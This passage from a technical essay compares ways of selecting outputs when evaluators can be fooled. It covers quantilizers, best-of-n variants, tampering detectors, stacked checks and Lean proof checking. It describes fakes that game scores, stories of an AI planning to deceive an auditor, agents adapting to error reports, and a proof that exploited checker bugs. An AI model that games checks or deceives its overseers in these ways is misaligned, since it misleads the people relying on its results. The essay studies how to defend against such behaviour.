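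The argument shows that the two can achieve similar scores, up to a constant number of extra bits, but not that they do similar harm. The safety of a quantilizer depends on what it chooses from as well as on how few bits it uses. An optimizer whose ten bits can only pick one of 1,024 samples from a predictor is equivalent to best-of-1,024, so the n-times bound applies to it. If it can instead use its ten bits to specify a short program, the bound is not useful, because the program may be an unlikely sample from the predictor. The constant matters too, since 20 extra bits correspond to a change in $q$ by a factor of about a million.

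### When imitation or optimization has the better guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizing with imitating the base distribution and with choosing the highest-scoring action. The true value of an action is its explicit reward $U$, which the designer wrote down, plus an implicit reward $I$, which the designer left out. Carey assumes that the average of $I$ in human demonstrations is no lower than $-k$, because even if people forget to mention a mistake, they should rarely make it themselves.

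The best strategy in the worst case depends on how the explicit reward can be wrong:

- If actions can be much worse than they look but never better, a quantilizer's true value is at least $E_Q[U]-k/q$. Some choice of $q$ then gives the best guarantee. If actions can also be better than they look by up to $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)c/q$, which is $99c$ at $q=1\%$.
- If actions can be much better than they look but worse only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives the best guarantee.
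- If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Actions that are better than they look are a problem because their hidden benefits can offset the hidden harms of other actions in the average. If a base distribution contains large hidden benefits and equally large hidden harms, they average to zero, but a quantilizer might keep the harms and discard the benefits. Fakes tend to be worse than they look, since their records overstate their value. But an evaluator that gives low scores to unusual but excellent work would weaken the guarantee.

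Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line, but the explicit reward was based on how far right it was. In the second, a robot had to move forwards, but the explicit reward was for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which players could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward.

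Reinforcement learning got a high explicit reward but a low true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A 1% quantilizer also did much better than imitation with the robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, the only task where the theory gave quantilizing a guarantee. The size of the data sets may partly explain the difference, because the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations for the robot but only about four for pinball.

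### Softer versions of best-of-n

The next two methods come from Khalaf and colleagues, who call their general approach hedging. Soft best-of-n, which they adapt from earlier work, draws $n$ samples and picks sample $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. At $\lambda=0$ every sample is equally likely to be picked, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

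If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n can't make any output more than $e^\lambda$ times as likely as it is under the predictor, however large $n$ is. Each sample's weight is between 1 and $e^\lambda$, so the $n$ weights add up to at least $n$, and the user picks any given sample with a probability of at most $e^\lambda/n$. An output $y$ appears $n\,p(y)$ times on average among the samples, so the user picks it with a probability of at most $e^\lambda p(y)$.

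The benefit depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose fakes score 1, real successes 0.9 and failures 0, and a pool of 1,000 contains one fake and ten real successes. Best-of-n always picks the fake. With $\lambda=10$, soft best-of-n picks the fake 21% of the time, a real success 78% of the time and a failure 1% of the time. A real success is more likely because the fake's slightly higher score gives it only 2.7 times the weight of each of the ten real successes.

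This advantage mostly disappears if the user converts scores to percentiles first. With the graded evaluator and a very large pool, soft best-of-n at $\lambda=240$ returns a fake about 21% of the time and a real success about 72% of the time, the same rates as best-of-240.

Best-of-Poisson is meant to imitate ideal KL-penalised training without training anything. The user draws a number from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean $\mu$, adds one, draws that many samples and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method's KL divergence is within about 0.007 nats of the ideal for the same average score. It can make an output at most $\mu+1$ times as likely, which is the average number of samples drawn. However, it is no better than best-of-n at avoiding fakes. In the running example, it too returns a fake about 21% of the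 time when it draws 240 samples on average.

Each method has a parameter that someone must choose, and HedgeTune is an algorithm for choosing it. The user collects samples with both apparent scores and true values, and converts the apparent scores to percentiles. If $v(u)$ is the average true value at percentile $u$, then the average true value of best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

HedgeTune searches for the $n$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ at which the average true value stops rising. It relies on the theorem that this curve turns at most once, which an earlier section showed to be false in general. The proof wrongly treats a function as fixed although it changes with the parameter. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if the true value rises and then falls only once as the apparent score increases. In other cases, HedgeTune could find the bottom of a dip instead of a peak. Calculating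 the average for every feasible $n$ and choosing the $n$ with the highest average would avoid this.

Khalaf and colleagues first used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the apparent score misleading at the top of its range. When it was misleading for only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores served as the true rewards. Where best-of-n eventually got worse, a well-chosen parameter avoided the decline. Where a small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best choice was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the scores.

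### A penalty on making rare samples common

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection procedure can do with an imperfect evaluator. Their answer depends on two numbers. One is the evaluator's average squared error over the base distribution, $\varepsilon^2$. The other measures how well the base distribution covers the outputs the user wants. If $\pi^*$ is the distribution the user would ideally sample from, its coverage coefficient is

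$$C=E_{x\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

If the user wants any real success, and 1% of samples are real successes, then $C=100$. A higher number means worse coverage.

For any procedure, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the base distribution allows, there is a problem on which the procedure falls short of the ideal by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Suppose the scores are exact except for the 0.1% of samples that are fakes, which get 1 instead of 0. Then $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, and the worst-case shortfall is at least about 0.08. The pass/fail filter in the running example returned a real success 91% of the time, a shortfall of 0.09. More elaborate selection with the same scores can't remove this shortfall in every case, but a better evaluator or a predictor that succeeds more often can reduce it.

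They also prove that best-of-N can get worse as $N$ grows. On some problems, its shortfall is at least proportional to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the evaluator's average squared error. As a simplified case, suppose one sample in $N$ looks like the best possible answer but is worse than it looks by an amount $e$, and all other scores are exact. Then $\varepsilon^2=e^2/N$, so $e=\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. A pool of $N$ contains at least one such sample about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then picks it. An evaluator with a small average error can therefore still be badly wrong about the sample that gets picked.

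The theorem uses a different problem for each $N$, so it doesn't show that every evaluator fails in this way, but it does show that a small average error isn't enough to make a large $N$ safe. Even with the best $N$, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lower bound for all procedures shrinks like $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.05 and 0.01 at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

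The alternative they propose, called InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower bound up to a constant. It penalises chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between 1 and the factor by which selection changes each sample's probability. Turning a one-in-a-thousand fake into a certainty costs only 6.9 nats of KL divergence, but about 500 units of chi-squared divergence. The algorithm has three steps:

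1. Draw $N$ samples and find a cut-off $\ell$ at which the weights $w(x)=\max\{0,(s(x)-\ell)/\beta\}$ average 1. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. Go through a further batch of samples and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted sample, or an unselected one if the batch runs out.

The procedure resembles a quantilizer, except that a sample's weight rises steadily with its score instead of being the same for every sample above a cut-off. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $1/\beta+1$, so for a fixed $\beta$, drawing more samples doesn't make selection any stronger.

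As before, fakes score 1, real successes 0.9 and failures 0. The procedure then returns a fake 10% of the time at $\beta=0.01$, 18% of the time at $\beta=0.001$ and always at $\beta=0.0001$. These figures assume that $N$ is large enough for the algorithm to work as intended, and increasing $N$ further doesn't change them. Reducing $\beta$ too far has the same effect as choosing too small a $q$.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and chemistry questions, drawing up to 8,192 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N with the weakest reward model rose at first and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of their method kept rising. With the model Phi-3-Mini and the same reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model,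 best-of-N gained slightly more than their method, 13.1% against 12.4%.

The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers used its best $\beta$ but a fixed $N$ for best-of-N. Many of the differences were also not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is nearly optimal in that case. They expect the new method to have a larger advantage on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

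### Penalising unfamiliar samples

Yu and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the chi-squared method, consider it too conservative because it limits every large increase in probability, even for samples on which the evaluator is reliable. Their own method, caution, lowers the scores of individual samples that look unfamiliar.

They take the reward model's internal representation of an answer and train a small network to predict it, using ordinary answers from the language model. The small network learns to predict representations of typical answers but makes larger errors on unusual ones. If $\alpha(x)$ is its squared error on answer $x$, the user keeps the answer with the highest value of

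$$s(x)-\lambda\,\alpha(x).$$

Training the network requires only prompts and the language model's own answers, so nobody has to label which answers are correct. The table shows accuracy with a small Llama model. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K problems, and the other two sets contain harder mathematics and general reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: 512 answers | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: 512 answers | BigBench-Hard: peak | BigBench-Hard: 512 answers |
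|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Score and familiarity | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard but didn't eliminate it. On the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that the reward model was unreliable there, but it also leaves unclear what familiarity measures. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from 1st to 996th of 1,000 answers, while a short, correctly formatted answer to another problem rose from 976th to 1st. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers in the expected format.

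A larger predictor network reproduced the reward model's representations with about half the error of the smaller ones, but was slightly less accurate as a detector. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had also become good at reproducing the representations of unusual answers.

### Calibrating when nobody detects the fakes

All of these methods except caution's detector are calibrated against information about true outcomes. A fake that fools the evaluator may also fool whoever supplies that information. The effect of such an error differs greatly between methods.

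HedgeTune can recommend far too many samples if its user mistakes fakes for real successes. In the graded version of the running example, a user who recognises fakes would find that best-of-n works best near $n=240$. For a user who doesn't, the measured success rate is $1-0.989^n$, which rises with every extra sample, so HedgeTune would recommend the largest pool available. At $n=10{,}000$, that user would measure a success rate of almost 100%, while the real rate would be under 0.1%. Even someone who recognises every fake might never see one, because 1,000 calibration samples have a 37% chance of containing none.

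If a user underestimates how often samples are fake, a quantilizer's risk grows in proportion to the error. Suppose a user tolerates a 2% risk of getting a fake and believes that one sample in 10,000 is fake, when the true rate is one in 1,000. They will choose $q=0.5\%$, which still limits how strongly samples are selected but allows up to a 20% chance of a fake, ten times the risk they intended.

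The chi-squared method is less sensitive in this example. In theory, $\beta$ should be about $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$. With the earlier scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and ignoring constants, a user who recognises the fakes would set $\beta$ to about 0.0033 and get a fake 12% of the time. A user who mistakes them for real successes would set it to about 0.001 and get a fake 18% of the time. But this low sensitivity depends on the remaining errors in the scores. If the evaluator appeared to make no errors, the formula would give $\beta=0$, and the procedure would return only the top-scoring samples, which are all fakes.

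Caution's detector uses no labels, so false labels can't affect it, though they could still affect the choice of $\lambda$. Its weakness is that it measures whether an answer looks unusual. Footage of a replica that is identical to footage of the real diamond gets the same familiarity score. An invented result written in the style of an ordinary paper may look more familiar than a real discovery, and the penalty would then favour the fake.

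## Checking results with evidence that selection has not used

A result may be fake however carefully a user selects it. Further evidence can help only if fakes produce it less often than real successes do.

### What one more check is worth

In the harder version of the running example, ten fakes pass the first check for every real success. A second check that passes every real success but only 1% of the fakes cuts the share of fakes from 91% to about 9%, just as improving the first check would. But if the forgery that gets a fake past the first check also gets it past the second, the share stays at 91%.

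If the new check passed 1% of the fakes but only half of the real successes, about 17% of the remaining results would be fake. Rejecting half of the real successes matters little if the user can keep sampling, but a user with a single result might throw away a real one.

Using several checks helps much more if their errors on fakes are independent. The table starts with the same ten fakes per real success and adds checks that each pass every real success and a tenth of the fakes. In the middle column of results, 5% of the fakes are good enough to pass every check, and the checks' errors on the rest are independent.

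| Checks added | Fakes, if checks fail independently | Fakes, if 5% of them fool every check | Fakes, if the same tenth fools every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 33% | 50% |

The columns are the same after one check, so the quality of each check alone doesn't show which column applies. Agreement on ordinary samples doesn't show it either, because two good checks will agree on most real successes and obvious failures whether or not they share a weakness. The user would have to run both checks on known fakes. Out of 1,000 fakes, about 10 would pass both if the checks failed independently, and about 53 would if 5% of fakes could pass any check. But the fakes that pass every check are the least likely to be in a collection of known fakes.

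### Adding observations to the condition

To exclude parodies, Hubinger and colleagues would add observations to a condition, such as technical reviews and news coverage, that parodies seldom come with. The same arithmetic applies to these observations. Some real successes lack them too, whereas a deceiver who can forge any record will supply whatever the condition requires.

Suppose that for every 10 real textbooks, a predictor expects 100 parodies and 0.1 forgeries by such a deceiver. Suppose also that each added observation independently appears with half of the real textbooks, 5% of the parodies and all of the forgeries.

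| Observations added | Real textbook | Parody | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 76% | under 0.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 8.9% | under 0.1% | 91% |

The first three observations help, but each one after that removes more real textbooks than fakes. The best observations to add are those that accompany nearly every real success, such as the textbook still being online on days other than 1 April. These remove few real textbooks, so adding them does almost no harm even if a deceiver can fake them.

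Hubinger and colleagues mention another drawback. If the observations are unlikely enough, the best explanation for them may be that somebody wrote them as a prompt. The predictor might then continue with a longer prompt instead of a textbook. They think developers have to solve this problem anyway, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

### Does holding a check back make it better?

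For independent samples from a fixed predictor, the share of fakes among accepted results is the same whether a pass/fail check is used during the search or, as is commonly advised, kept out of it and run only on the result. A user can require every sample to pass checks A and B, or can sample until something passes A, run B on it, and resume sampling if it fails B. Either way, the user ends up with a random draw from the samples that pass both.

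Holding B back can still save money. At the harder goal, 110 of every 100,000 samples pass A, so the user runs B only 110 times. B rejects 99 of those 110, which also shows how poor A is.

Graded scores are different. Suppose the user has 1,000 samples and two evaluators whose errors are independent. As in the winner's curse example, the true value and each evaluator's error have a variance of 1.

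| The user picks the highest | Winner's true value | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Average of both scores | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Using both scores to choose a sample finds a better one, but both scores then overstate its value. If one score is held back, it is right on average because it had no part in the choice. The choice is slightly worse but the estimate is much better, and a user who has to decide whether to trust the chosen sample may well prefer that.

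Picking the sample with the highest score from the second evaluator, B, can be much riskier than picking at random among those that pass both checks. Suppose the one fake in a hundred that passes B also gets B's highest score. In a pool of 100,000 samples at the harder goal, a user would then get a fake about 63% of the time by picking the highest B score, compared with about 9% by picking at random.

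A check also loses value when later samples adapt to it. If an agent reads B's error reports and keeps revising its work, the share of fakes that pass B might rise from 1% to 50%, which would return the share of fakes among the results to 83%. The agent can't see SpecBench's hidden tests or AIDE²'s hidden grade, which guards against this. Hiding them from the agent isn't enough, though, if the user reads the reports and rewrites the prompt after every failure.

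### Detecting tampered measurements

A forgery that no camera reveals may still be detectable in the predictor's computation, which has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. A check that uses this information might miss different fakes than the cameras do.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned this idea into a task. Several measurements all indicate that an outcome happened, and a detector has to tell whether it did. The developers have a trusted set of simple cases, where they can rule out tampering, and an untrusted set, where some apparent successes are fake but nobody knows which. The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5.

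One of their four data sets puts the diamond in a short Python program. The vault is a list, and a "robber" and a "protector" run code that may change it. The program then measures the greatest hardness and shine in the vault and checks whether the printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and print the description.

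Another data set contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that must reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and studies the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of making the money. A third data set uses programs that pass their tests but may be wrong, and the fourth is an artificial puzzle about edited texts.

One method treated disagreement between measurements as a sign of failed tampering. For example, if an object is as hard as a diamond but doesn't shine like one, somebody has probably tried to fake it. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to tell cases where the measurements disagreed from trusted cases. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar to failed tampering inside the model.

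This method did best on the stories and the text puzzle, though it was far from perfect on either. Four methods beat simple baselines on the vault programs. On the programs with tests, the baselines did better than the new methods, perhaps because the model could not predict the test results well. The models had at most seven billion parameters, and people designed the tampering by hand, so these 2023 results are a starting point and can't show what detectors for current models could achieve.

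The method needs some tampering that fools only some of the instruments, because the classifier learns from disagreements between their measurements. The more often the instruments are fooled together, the fewer disagreements it has to learn from. If a forger always fools either all of them or none, the measurements never disagree.

A detector with a score of 0.9 may also help less than it seems. Suppose real and fake successes get scores that follow bell curves of equal width, and there are again ten fakes per real success. A threshold that passes 90% of the real successes also passes about 30% of the fakes, so 77% of the results that pass are still fake. To cut that share to 9%, the user would have to reject nine in ten real successes. Someone who can keep sampling could accept that loss, but such a strict threshold relies on the extreme end of the detector's scores, where evaluators are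 often least reliable. Roger and colleagues tested only how well their detectors ranked cases and did not study how to choose a threshold.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a check that almost no fake passes. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks the proofs. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues raised the doubts that such proofs cover little of what people want and that checkers may have weaknesses. Both doubts were harder to test then.

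OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a result that many people wanted. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth force can make the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without limit in a finite time.

Separate groups of agents tried to prove and to disprove that flows stay smooth, and the researchers passed the most useful ideas from each group to others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

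Fakes could easily spread in a search that feeds selected work back to so many agents. But the kernel applies the same rules to a proof however many attempts came before it. Even if the agents had produced a million convincing but flawed proofs for every valid one, and a checker accepted one flawed proof in a billion, only about 0.1% of the accepted proofs would be fake.

This narrows the first doubt of Hubinger and colleagues but does not remove it. Formal verification now reaches some of the hardest questions in mathematics, but it cannot check whether a drug works or whether a textbook on aligning AI is right.

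Their worry about weaknesses in the checker has also come true once. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" made with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report.

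The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel that another programmer had written independently. Nanoda correctly handled the step that Lean got wrong, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Two unrelated bugs would almost never let the same random mistake through, but a search can exploit both. Checks that fail independently on ordinary errors may therefore fail together on a proof built to pass them. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

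A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of the design. Separately written code still seems worthwhile. When the Lean team later found more mistakes in the kernel with the help of an AI specialised in security, the current version of nanoda caught all of them.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one they wanted. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader thought a wrongly written statement was a more likely problem than a bug in Lean. That seems right when nobody has built the proof to exploit a bug.

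Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the simple example of trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\ge3$. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove the false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse.

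In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $6-20$ gives 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a difference of this kind, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as summing to every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but they were no better than one check here because none of them tested whether the statement was correctly written.

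A user can avoid part of this problem by writing the statement first. Reservoir's *Comparator* documents a program that checks a submitted proof's steps and axioms and compares the proof with the user's own statement. The program compiles the submission in isolation. The instructions warn against compiling the submission beforehand, because it could alter the file that contains the user's statement. With the nanoda kernel switched on, the user only has to trust that one of the two kernels is correct.

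But the user's statement may have a loophole. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and asks for an equivalent claim, hoping to get "true" or "false". A solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. Comparator's documentation therefore recommends a further check, possibly by a person, whenever solvers supply their own definitions.

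Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and nobody was known to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. Xena regards the proof's existence as the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false.

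Readers also have to check which result the code proves. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

A valid formal proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes OpenAI's theorem, but found that the code doesn't follow the written proof. One lemma in the written proof controls a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the code needs $m+5$ and is proved differently. In a simpler test, they gave ChatGPT a proof that factorised a polynomial wrongly and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT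 returned a valid proof with the right factors.

They don't say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the code, but anyone reusing a lemma from the paper should check it like any other human or AI argument.

### Asking for less

Where no good check exists, a user can choose an easier goal. In the running example, this lowers the odds of a fake from 10 to 0.1, as much as a check that stops 99% of fakes. Choosing an easier goal works even if the fakes are perfect, provided that they are no more common at that goal. If the user also had a check that stops 99% of fakes, about 0.1% of the results would be fake.

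Hubinger and colleagues suggest a smaller request of this kind. Before asking a predictor for a full solution to AI alignment, users could ask it for research on how to condition predictors safely. People are more likely to make progress on this smaller problem, so a human author becomes more probable relative to a deceptive AI. The output might show that the predicted researchers never find a safe method, which would be bad news for a developer whose plans depend on one.

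They also consider asking only for work that people would probably produce anyway, which gives up much of what a powerful model could do. They hope careful conditioning could extend the safe range to the best work any group of humans might conceivably produce, but they expect developers to need other methods beyond that.

How much ambition to give up depends on the available check. Let a real success at the easier goal be worth 1 and one at the harder goal be worth $v$, and let a fake cost $h$. With only the first check, 1 in 11 accepted results at the harder goal is real, compared with 10 in 11 at the easier one. Ignoring the cost of sampling, an accepted result at the harder goal is worth more on average only if

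$$v>10+9h.$$

If a fake does as much harm as an easier success does good, the harder success has to be worth more than 19 times as much as the easier one. With the check that stops 99% of fakes, this falls to about 1.2 times. A mathematician with a proof checker can therefore reasonably set agents to work on a Millennium problem, while someone who can only read the agents' paper should start with a smaller question.
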